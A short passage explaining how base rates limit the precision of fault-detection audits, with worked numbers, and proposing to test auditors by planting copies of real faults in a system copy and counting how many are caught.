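Experiments also can't show how often real tools are faulty, and Juarez and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't estimate this. The rarer faults are, the less likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tools have a fault, and an audit detects 80% of the faulty tools but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so 30% of its alarms would be correct. If half the tools were faulty, 89% of its alarms would be correct.

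An institution can make the test more realistic by planting copies of faults that have actually happened. In a copy of its own system, it could swap two formulas, set one field to zero or change a single weight by a tenth, then give the auditor the resulting scores mixed with untouched ones. If the auditor finds all of the first ten planted faults, the true detection rate for faults like these could still be as low as 74%. Showing that the rate is at least 95% takes about 60 planted faults without a miss.
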